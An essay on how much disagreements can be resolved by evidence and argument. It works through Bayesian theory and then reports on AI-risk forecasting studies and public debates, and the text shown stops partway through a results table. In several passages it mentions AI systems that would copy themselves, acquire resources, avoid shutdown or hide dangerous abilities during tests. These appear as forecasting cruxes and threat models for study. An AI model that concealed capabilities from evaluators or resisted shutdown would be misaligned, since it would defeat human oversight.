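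Good's theorem has other conditions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion clearly false without them. One is that making the observation must not affect whatever the decision depends on. Drilling into the dam might crack it, and a heated argument can leave two colleagues unable to work together. The theorem also assumes precise credences. *Can free evidence be bad* shows that it doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing theories of how they should make decisions, so a skeptic who has suspended judgment at "anywhere from 0 to 30%" can't simply rely on it.

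### Why each side expects the other to move

Neither engineer expects the inspection to change their credence on average. A has a 27.5% chance of rising to 72.7% and a 72.5% chance of falling to 6.9%, which average 25%, A's current credence. B's possible credences likewise average 1%. This is true of any Bayesian, because someone who expected the evidence to raise their credence should have raised it already. But it is no reason to skip the inspection, because A's credence is certain to change a lot and A just doesn't know in which direction.

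Their forecasts for each other are different. A thinks a positive result is much more likely than B does, so A expects B's credence to average

0.275 × 7.5% + 0.725 × 0.2% ≈ 2.2%

B uses the lower chance of a positive result and expects A's credence to average

0.107 × 72.7% + 0.893 × 6.9% ≈ 13.9%

Each expects to stay put on average while the other moves closer.

Kartik, Lee and Suen proved in *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) that this happens quite generally. If two Bayesians know each other's priors and agree about how reliable a source of evidence is, each will expect the evidence to move the other's estimate toward their own prior. The more informative the source, the further each expects the other to move, though never past their own prior. If the inspection were perfect, A would expect B's credence to average 25%, and B would expect A's to average 1%. The theorem needs extra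 conditions when there are many possible answers, but these always hold for a claim that is simply true or false.

Both engineers also expect the gap between their credences, now 24 percentage points, to shrink. A expects it to average 22.8 points after the inspection and B expects 12.9, so they can't both be right. A colleague whose credence in a crack was 5% would expect A to fall only to 15.8% and B to rise only to 1.2%. Anyone whose credence lay between theirs would think both engineers were overestimating how far the other would move.

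The averages also combine very different possible outcomes. Even by A's own estimate, a negative result is most likely, and it would leave B at 0.2%, more confident than before that A had been wrong. A positive result would move them 65 points apart.

Even after a negative result lowered A's credence to 6.9%, A would expect another inspection to raise B's from 0.2% to 0.3%. As long as two people disagree and there is informative evidence left that they would read in the same way, each can rightly expect another round to bring the other closer. That holds after every round, so it doesn't help them decide when to stop.

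### Value of information and value of discrimination

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's credence in the disputed claim. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, compares cruxes using two measures. Value of information (VOI) is the expected change in one person's credence from learning the answer. Value of discrimination (VOD) is the expected change in the gap between two people's credences.

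Both measures use the logarithmic score, which rates a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If the right probability is p and someone uses q instead, their average score is worse by

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where the logarithms are to base 10. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If U is the disputed claim and C is a possible event, such as a laboratory finding that an AI system can evade shutdown, then

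VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

VOI weights the size of each possible update by how likely the person thinks it is. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often mattered more than one from 15% to 18%.

In one of their examples, a concerned participant has a credence of 25% in an AI-caused existential catastrophe. The participant gives some event a 20% chance, and would move to 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it didn't. These figures are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is 25%. D is 0.0536 for the large move down and 0.0025 for the small move up, so

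VOI = 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0127

This number means little on its own. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends dividing it by the VOI of learning for certain whether the claim is true, which is 0.244 for someone at 25%. The event therefore provides about 5% of the VOI that certainty would. The division matters most when comparing people with very different credences. A skeptic at 1% who would move to 3.37% if a 20% event happened, and to 0.41% if it didn't, has a VOI of only 0.0023, but that is over 9% of the most the skeptic could learn.

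VOI doesn't measure practical value. The dam inspection has about 24% of the maximum VOI for B, yet its result couldn't change what B recommends. The measure also depends on people predicting their own updates correctly, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that people can do this.

To calculate VOD, start with how far apart two people are now. If their credences are a and b, their disagreement is what each would gain by adopting the other's credence if the other were right, added together:

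D(a, b) + D(b, a) = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

The right-hand side is the gap between their credences multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between their odds. For the engineers it is 0.24 × log 33, or 0.364. VOD is this disagreement minus the disagreement expected once the answer is known. The two people may assign different probabilities to an answer, so Rosenberg and colleagues combine the probabilities by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The engineers' probabilities of a positive inspection, 27.5% and 10.7%, combine to 17.6%. The expected disagreement is then 0.258, which makes the VOD 0.107, or 29% of the original disagreement.

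If VOD is positive, the question is a convergent crux, and the answer should bring the two people closer. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate an ideal crux with two imaginary people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and 40%. Both think extinction would be very likely if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it didn't, but the first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second 44%. Almost their whole disagreement is about growth, so over 99% of it should be gone by 2030. The best cruxes that the study's real participants found were far weaker.

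If VOD is negative, the question is a divergent crux, and the answer should push the two people further apart. The event that would lower the concerned participant's credence from 25% to 6.2% can be a divergent crux. Suppose a skeptic at 1% gives the event only a 3% chance and wouldn't move either way. If the event doesn't happen, which is likely, the participant will rise to 29.7% while the skeptic stays at 1%. The skeptic expects the participant's credence to rise to about 29% on average, the reverse of what Kartik and colleagues' theorem would predict. The theorem doesn't apply because the two disagree about what the event would show.

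The participant still has good reason to investigate this question, though not as a way to reach agreement with the skeptic. Before another round, it would help if they both wrote down how likely they think each answer is and what they would believe after learning it. This takes a few minutes and might spare them an evening of unproductive argument.

### Reasons to go on without persuading anyone

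People can gain from an argument even if their opponent never changes their mind. For example, they may become better informed. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, describes Graham Oddie's version of Good's theorem, which concerns accuracy instead of practical payoffs. Gathering evidence never lowers the accuracy a person expects their credences to have, and very often raises it. B could therefore want the inspection out of curiosity alone.

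An opponent is also good at finding mistakes because they have more reason than a friend to look for them. *Deep Disagreements*, a book chapter that replies to Fogelin, adds that arguing can improve people's understanding of their own views and of each other's. This benefit shrinks as the argument goes on, so the skeptic probably learns more about the researcher's view in the first two hours than in the next twenty.

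Sometimes the listeners gain the most from an argument. Suppose the town council's credence in a crack is 8%, just below the level at which it would pay for repairs. The inspection is worth £4.84 million to the council, more than twice what it is worth to A. An equally informative public argument could be well worth having even though neither engineer would gain much from it. But an audience may respond to how well somebody speaks, which would make the argument less informative than the inspection.

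The engineers could also argue about what to do instead of what is true. Suppose they order two independent inspections. If both are positive, A's probability will be 96% and B's 39%, and both will want repairs. If both are negative, A's will be 1.6% and B's lower still, and neither will want repairs. They would recommend different things only if the results were mixed, and each puts the chance of that at around 20%. They can therefore agree now on what the town should do if the results match, and negotiate over the mixed case, even though they still disagree just as much about the dam. The skeptic and the researcher could look for a similar agreement on safety testing. For people who have to act together, the chance of such an agreement is often the best reason to keep talking.

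### Reasons to stop early

Repetition is the most common reason to stop. B's plan for two inspections depended on their errors being independent, and B would learn much less from a second visit by the same inspector with the same faulty instrument. The same goes for hearing a familiar argument again. A new example may still help someone grasp an old point, but this becomes less likely after several examples.

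Bad faith is another reason to stop. Someone who would make the same case whether or not it was true provides no evidence by making it, since its likelihood ratio is 1. They may still produce documents that others can check, though they will have chosen which ones to show. Arguing with them may be useful for an audience, or for working out what they want in a negotiation, but not for learning what they think.

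A sincere person can be just as hard to persuade. *Deep Disagreements* discusses writers on the American neo-reactionary right who believe that the universities and the press have brainwashed their opponents. When their arguments persuade nobody, they can blame the brainwashing. The chapter points out that their opponents could say the same about them, so both sides still have to prove their case. It still finds some hope in these writers because they seem to enjoy a good argument. That may be too optimistic, because someone who can explain away any reply won't be persuaded by a better one.

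The chapter also warns against giving up too soon. Someone who mistakes a hard disagreement for a hopeless one loses the chance to reason with a person they could have persuaded, and perhaps to learn something. This is a strong reason to make a first serious attempt but a weaker reason to make a tenth, because each failure is some evidence that the disagreement is hopeless, and because people who stop can start again if something new turns up.

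The philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) that people sometimes shouldn't engage with an argument open-mindedly even once. He takes open-mindedness to mean being willing to lose confidence if they found every step convincing and couldn't locate a flaw. But people can know that a conclusion is false without being able to say what is wrong with the argument for it, much as they know that a magician hasn't sawn anyone in half. In such cases, Fantl thinks, they shouldn't be willing to lose confidence. Engaging with a closed mind can mislead an opponent who thinks they have a chance of being heard, so sometimes it is better not to engage at all.

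This doesn't conflict with Good's theorem, even if listening takes no effort, because the theorem assumes that people will give the evidence its proper weight. Suppose an amateur fails to find a flaw in a professional's argument 90% of the time when its conclusion is true and 80% of the time when it is false. Failing to find one should raise the amateur's confidence in the conclusion from 1% to only about 1.1%. An amateur who knows that their confidence would in fact rise to 30% has a reason not to listen.

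Anyone could misuse this reasoning to ignore any expert. Fantl's argument is about people who know that the conclusion is false, which takes more than confidence. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% doesn't claim to know that one will happen. A skeptic who puts it at 0.12% might claim to know that one won't, but would need good grounds, and much of their disagreement is about whether the skeptic has them.

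## What happened when AI risk skeptics and concerned researchers worked together?

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a group of AI risk skeptics and a group of concerned researchers to argue about AI for eight weeks. It did this because a larger study the year before had barely changed the views of people on either side. The skeptic's 0.12% and the concerned researcher's 20% are the two groups' median forecasts at the end of the eight weeks.

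### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of disasters involving AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. According to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, 89 were superforecasters (generalists with top records of accuracy on short-range questions) and 80 were experts in fields related to the risks.

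According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, one aim of the tournament was to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that gave participants an incentive to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

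AI experts and superforecasters didn't persuade each other much about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years. After the first 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

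Readers suggested reasons why so few people had changed their views. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. One participant hadn't noticed anyone with much expertise in machine learning, and another said that the team discussions had dwindled. Rosenberg and colleagues designed the second study partly to test these explanations.

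### Eight weeks in 2023

The project's organizers recruited 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

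This recruiting addressed the complaint that nobody had made the case for concern properly. But the concerned group came largely from one network, so its starting median of 25% shouldn't be taken as the view of AI experts in general. The experts in the tournament had been far less worried about extinction, which was most of what the new study asked about. The organisers also looked for people who would collaborate well, so the results may be more favourable than an ordinary quarrel would produce.

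The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A world in which machines took control and left most people alive wouldn't count.

Before the discussions, the organisers asked the skeptics to read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive, along with other material suggested by Open Philanthropy's staff. Most of the skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Between calls, participants argued on a private forum, where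 moderators stepped in a few times when the exchanges became combative. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for a ten-minute forecast, and chose four for about an hour's work each.

### Who moved, and why

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
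|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned participants, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The two groups' median forecasts moved slightly closer together, but the skeptics' mean fell, so by that measure the skeptics moved away from the concerned group. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs.

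In a group of 11, the median is one person's forecast. The same participant held the concerned group's median at the start and at the end, and lowered their forecast from 25% to 20% because the public had reacted to AI more seriously in those months than they had expected. OpenAI had just released its language model GPT-4, and governments were starting to respond. If this person had ignored the news, the group's median would have stayed at 25%. The skeptic who ended at 0.12% had started at 0.1%, and attributed the change to uncertainty about how AI would develop and the possibility that people might come to depend on it too much to restrict it.

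Two more of the six concerned participants who changed their forecasts gave similar reasons. One halved a forecast of 60%, partly because leading figures in AI had signed a public statement about the risk, and the other had begun to take regulation into account. A fourth had learned that other human species fared less badly after ours appeared than he or she had thought. Only one, who went from 65% to 55%, credited the project's discussions, which had made it seem more likely that an AI could take over without killing everyone. The sixth gave no reason.

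Some skeptics raised their forecasts for philosophically interesting reasons. One doubled a very low forecast because most people's were higher, a small move toward other people's views in the sense discussed earlier. Another saw about a 50% chance of changing their forecast in the next seven years, and thought any change would almost certainly be upward. This skeptic concluded that the forecast was probably already too low and multiplied it by ten.

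The same person later adjusted the number of zeros again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Such tiny probabilities are hard to elicit. Another skeptic first gave 0.2%, then worked through a chain of smaller questions about AI risk, arrived at a figure about a hundred times lower, and compromised on 0.1%. The comparison between the groups depends heavily on these small numbers. If the median skeptic had said 0.5% instead of 0.12%, which would feel like much the same opinion to many people, the two sides' odds would differ by a factor of about 50 instead of 208.

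The study also had no comparison group of people who followed the news without arguing, so nobody knows how much the forecasts would have moved anyway.

### Did they fail to understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations of the disagreement. The first, which the tournament's critics had favoured, was that the two sides hadn't engaged properly or didn't understand each other.

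At the end, everyone wrote down the best arguments on both sides. The concerned participants correctly reported that skeptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing every human is hard, and that the case for worry was mostly theoretical. The skeptics correctly reported that the concerned group thought AI was advancing fast and that nobody knew how to make it safe. The skeptics could also explain instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

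Seven skeptics and six concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, while one skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some people still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them or got the facts wrong.

The report calls this moderate evidence against the first explanation in its summary and strong evidence in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because listing someone's arguments is a fairly low standard of understanding and the organisers themselves judged how well the lists matched. But these superforecasters had spent about two working weeks on the arguments, so it is now hard to maintain the simplest version of the critics' explanation, which is that superforecasters were unworried because they hadn't heard them.

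### Were they expecting different things by 2030?

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should have been able to identify possible events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together.

The best convergent crux concerned METR, then called ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants estimated the chance that METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This question was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. No other question was the strongest for more than seven pairs.

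Even so, it wouldn't do much. The report illustrates this with a typical pair, to whom it gives the names Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| Chance that testers find these abilities by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

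The gap between Blake and Yael would grow to about 30 percentage points if the testers found the abilities, and shrink to about 19 if they didn't. The expected gap is about one point smaller than today's, which removes about 5% of their disagreement as measured by VOD. Nearly all of this reduction comes from Yael becoming less worried if the testers don't find the abilities. The median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if the testers found them, but the skeptic saw only a 1% chance of that happening.

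The concerned participants also disagreed about what the finding would mean. Five of them would raise their forecasts by between 5 and 20 points. But a participant called Ume would go from 60% to 3%, because a dangerous system clever enough to do these things would be unlikely to reveal them in a test, so a system that did reveal them was probably safe. The wording was also open to different readings. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project asked whether an AI could "avoid being deactivated" just by renting space for spare copies from several cloud companies, or would have to break into secure computing centres, which is much harder.

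Explosive economic growth was a worse crux for the real participants than for the imaginary pair in the previous section, who would have agreed almost completely once they knew whether AI had caused it. The participants forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median forecast was 43% among the concerned and 2% among the skeptics, and every skeptic's forecast was lower than every concerned participant's. But the 22 participants disagreed about what such growth would imply. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no connection. Vincent, a concerned participant, would put the chance of catastrophe at 60% with the growth and about 14% without it, because powerful AI is both useful and dangerous. Stella, who was also concerned, would put it at 1% with the growth and about 20%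 without it, because the question counted only production under human control, and people who had managed to control AI that powerful would probably go on doing so. In expectation, learning whether the growth had happened would move a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant further apart.

The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. Skeptics would learn most from progress in technologies that could kill everyone, and from AI systems that sought power, for example by swinging an election. The concerned participants would learn more from a war between major powers and from progress in alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If most alignment experts came to accept a solution in principle, the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk would drop to 2%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change.

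### Waiting for one's own side

For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would, in 2030, put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would say their estimates of the risk had halved.

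These were still weak cruxes. The superforecasters' change of mind had 1.15% of the maximum value of information (VOI) for the median skeptic and 0.43% for the median concerned participant. The alignment researchers' change of mind had 2.43% for the median concerned participant and none for the median skeptic. One skeptic explained that the researchers seemed to think very differently, so if their arguments weren't convincing now, it was unclear why a change in their own views would be.

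Rosenberg and colleagues think people probably didn't intend to copy their friends. If someone whose reasoning you trust has changed their mind by 2030, they have probably seen something that would change yours. This is a sensible way to treat a peer. Elga's account of Ann and Beth would predict that neither group learns much from members of the other changing their minds.

The most divergent crux in the study was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Riley, who was concerned, would lower a 30% forecast to 15% if they did and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic whose forecast was practically zero, would ignore them either way, which makes the disagreement harder to resolve. Both thought the researchers would probably stay worried, so learning the answer would be expected to increase their disagreement by about 10%. Somebody would still have to find out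 what would persuade the superforecasters.

All these cruxes look weak partly because of arithmetic. A skeptic at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, see more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%, so no question could have a large expected effect on their forecast in percentage points. But the participants may also have been bad at predicting how their views would change. The concerned group mostly said that new AI policies wouldn't change their forecasts much, but several of them later lowered their forecasts because politicians and the public had started paying attention. Their answers also changed when they had longer to think. When asked what their forecast would be if AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the concerned group gave a median of 37% in the ten-minute version of the question and 17% in the one-hour version. With so few participants,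 most of the rankings could easily have been different in another sample, though the two questions about changing minds held up fairly well when the organisers checked for this.

### Was it a disagreement about timing?

Both groups were confident that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work (the median was 90% among skeptics and 88% among concerned participants). They disagreed about how soon this would matter. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics. Skeptics expected some important tasks to keep requiring people, robots to lag behind software, and companies and governments to be slow to adopt what the laboratories produced.

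One participant suggested asking about a wider range of harms that AI might cause over a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When one of these harms first occurs | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
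| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

In the last row, the concerned group put the chance of severe harm at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%. These forecasts are surprisingly close for groups that disagreed so much about existential catastrophe. The skeptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each row may give a different person's forecast.

The long-run forecasts don't establish that the two groups disagreed only about dates. The list mixes extinction with outcomes that humanity could survive, the survey included no separate long-run figure for extinction, and nobody has a track record of forecasting the year 3023. For the years before 2100, the concerned group's median probability of an AI deliberately causing extinction was 12%, against 0.02% for the skeptics. The gap is not explained just by skeptics expecting a few survivors in remote places, because the medians for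 AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics.

Several skeptics thought their own forecasts were worryingly high. Blake said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". People who think this way could agree on a good deal of policy while still disagreeing about the probability.

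### Was it a disagreement about how to think?

The last explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that humans, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would be gone within decades, while the concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

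Teshi, a concerned participant, gave the clearest account of the difference. Skeptics tended to list what had to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while concerned participants did the same with what had to go right for humanity to survive. These methods can produce an extreme disagreement without extreme numbers on either side. If catastrophe takes five steps and each has a one in four chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is about 0.1%. If survival takes three steps and each has a 93% chance, the probability of catastrophe is about 20%.

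Both calculations are valid if their lists are complete. The first underestimates the risk if it omits routes to catastrophe, and the second overestimates it if it omits ways to survive. So the two sides could at least have argued about which routes were missing from each other's lists. It is harder to argue about why each side found its own list natural.

The groups also gave different weight to theoretical arguments. Concerned participants were willing to follow an argument through several steps to an outcome nobody had yet observed, while skeptics thought such arguments usually turn out to be wrong in practice. The report infers that the disagreement went beyond facts about AI, since people who disagreed only about facts would have changed their minds on learning new ones. That inference is weak because, as the report also says, the discussions produced little new evidence about AI. Two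 Bayesians with the same worldview but different priors would also have continued to disagree, as Alice and Bob did.

### Was it deep, and did the project fail?

This disagreement was only partly deep by the most useful test, which is whether the two sides agree on what would settle it. Most participants on both sides would have treated discovering dangerous abilities in AI systems as bad news, and the skeptics said that real demonstrations could persuade them where theory hadn't. Each side also conceded that its own way of reasoning sometimes fails, unlike a creationist who rejects every method of dating rocks.

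The dispute still showed some of the signs of deep disagreement. It kept turning into a dispute about whose judgment to trust, and the skeptics would have ignored the experts whom the concerned researchers found most informative. Nobody proposed a shared standard for how much a long theoretical argument should count. The two groups come close to Lynch's clash of epistemic principles on that question, although they disagreed about how much weight to give a method, not whether it had any value. Comparing how such arguments have fared in other fields, where neither side has as much at stake, might help them make progress.

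The project failed as an attempt at persuasion, but it did better at its stated aim of finding out why the two sides disagreed and which events by 2030 would narrow the gap. The results made it much less likely that they disagreed because they didn't know the arguments, and showed that some popular topics, such as whether AI would speed up American economic growth in the 2020s, hardly mattered to either side. The organisers found weaker cruxes than they had hoped for. They suggest that people who disagree this much probably can't have a single question that would bring them together, because they would then disagree less already. Their own imaginary pair, at 1% and 40% and divided by one question, is a counterexample, so a better crux may still exist. But these 22 people and the organisers considered 250 suggestions, which is some evidence that it would be hard to find.

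## What did public debates about AI risk achieve?

The skeptics and concerned researchers in the 2023 project argued in private and had agreed beforehand to look for cruxes. Most arguments about AI risk take place in front of an audience, so they can achieve something even if neither side changes its mind. They may persuade listeners, or at least leave a record that helps others understand the dispute.

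### Long arguments in writing

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about sudden AI takeoff in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction of a "fast, local increase in capability". He expected an AI that could improve its own design to become far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours. It could then quickly develop technologies that would take humans decades. He called this "FOOM". Hanson also took superhuman machines seriously, but expected them to arrive gradually, with many competing projects copying each other's improvements.

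Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed largely about what kind of reasoning to trust. Hanson preferred generalisations that had held up in economic history, where even the most important inventions had spread from firm to firm. Yudkowsky thought history contained no good precedent for a mind that redesigns itself, so people had to reason about how such a process would work. Fifteen years later, the participants in the 2023 project had much the same dispute about theoretical arguments.

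Hanson had co-written *Are Disagreements Honest?* four years earlier, so he knew that theorists regard a lasting disagreement as a problem. The contents list of the collected debate shows that he and Yudkowsky eventually turned to this problem. Yudkowsky's later posts include "True Sources of Disagreement" and "The Mechanics of Disagreement". One of Hanson's last posts is called "What Core Argument?", which suggests that they had made little progress. They did agree that people should have themselves frozen after death in the hope of being revived.

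Hanson and Yudkowsky did not persuade each other about AI takeoff. They debated it again live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson wrote about the subject again in 2014, according to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In April 2023 Hanson was a guest on the podcast episode "Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong", one of several conversations about AI risk listed in *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*.

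The debate was more useful as a record. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published the posts as a free book. According to the page for *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, the book also includes a transcript of the 2011 rematch, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report on how fast AI might take off. Because both men had written down what they expected and why, later readers could compare their predictions.

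Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for weeks about how superintelligence would arrive, but nobody measured how the debate affected its readers. One reader, writing for Econlib (2013), sided with Hanson on gradual takeoff but was surprised that he found superintelligence plausible at all, because the reader considered observation a better guide to the world than imagination.

In 2021 MIRI tried a more conversational format, publishing transcripts of text chats in which Yudkowsky argued with Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, and with Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center. Ngo also summarized his own position and Yudkowsky's as they went along. All three were already worried about AI, so they could argue about how the danger would arise.

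Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much a general theory of rational choice can tell us about future AI. Yudkowsky used expected utility theory to explain why very capable systems would be hard to control. Ngo thought such a deep theory should have made novel predictions that came true, and asked for examples. Yudkowsky conceded that it had rarely done so, because people had usually reached the same predictions earlier through shallower reasoning. That may well be true, but it leaves someone who doubts the theory with little to check.

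Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about takeoff, as Hanson and Yudkowsky had. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy visibly before it became powerful enough to take over, while Yudkowsky thought the decisive jump might come with little warning. They tried to find something about the next few years that they would predict differently. This was hard, because a sudden jump at the end is compatible with almost any trend before it. After many pages of debate, they agreed on one bet, about a mathematics contest, which committed both of them to a result that could count against their views.

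### The Munk Debate of 2023

At the Munk Debates, a Toronto series, the audience votes before and after each debate and the side that gains votes wins, so the speakers don't need to persuade each other. The motion on 22 June 2023 was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against it. After six-minute opening statements and short rebuttals, they had about 40 minutes of open discussion.

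Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 92% said they might change their minds, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, an online discussion of the result. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports that LeCun and Mitchell won by a swing of three percentage points, which implies that about 64% still supported the motion afterwards.

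That is weak evidence that anyone's arguments worked. The voting system apparently broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected votes by email, and the number of replies isn't known. If 300 people replied, a difference of three points could easily be due to chance. Those who replied may also have differed from the rest of the audience.

A few days later, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The three-point swing can't show how many people did, because it is a net figure in which switches in opposite directions cancel out. If 20% of the audience had moved against the motion and 17% in favour of it, the swing would still have been three points.

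Commenters in the online discussion suggested that a fall could have had little to do with who was right. The speakers didn't explain what an existential risk was until partway through, so some people may at first have voted out of general unease about AI. People with no strong opinion may also drift toward 50–50 when they hear two teams that sound equally clever. Other Munk Debates have moved their audiences much further, with a 28-point swing in 2013 on whether men are obsolete.

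The debaters' positions were closer in places than the motion suggested. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four before the debate (The Hub, 2023). LeCun compared making AI safe to making jet engines safe, and said that if people couldn't build a superhuman AI safely, they wouldn't build it. Bengio thought superhuman AI might be a few years or a few decades away, and that people should start working on the danger now. So LeCun could oppose the motion because he expected engineers to solve the problem, and Bengio could support it because they hadn't yet. The motion was unclear about whether "threat" meant the danger before or after precautions.

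Griffiths also asked the debaters which of their opponents' arguments they found most credible. The most useful answer came from LeCun, who said that the large language models of the day were "intrinsically unsafe", and that anyone who expected them to reach human-level intelligence just by getting bigger should expect the result to be unsafe too. This didn't worry him, because he thought the models lacked essential components and would disappear within five years. His answer suggests that a good crux was whether larger language models would reach human-level intelligence. If LeCun had come to believe they would, by his own account he would have had much more reason to worry.

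Mitchell said that the only plausible scenario was bad actors misusing AI, although she doubted that AI would give them a special new power to destroy humanity. Bengio had said that misuse by malicious or misguided people was the main thing he wanted the audience to remember. Tegmark didn't name an opposing argument and instead said it was encouraging that more researchers were taking the risk seriously.

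A debate aimed at understanding might have started with LeCun's claim about language models or with Bengio and Mitchell's disagreement about misuse. The speakers had little reason to start with either under the Munk format, because a concession could lose their team votes. The format also put LeCun and Mitchell on the same side, although LeCun had a plan for building human-level AI and Mitchell didn't expect AI to match people's abilities any time soon.

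### Who in an audience changes their mind?

A smaller event in 2026 gives a better picture of how listeners respond. On 11 March, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. After a 13-minute talk, he spent 35 minutes discussing counterarguments that Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

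*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience taken before and after the event. The surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

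How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard or read about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
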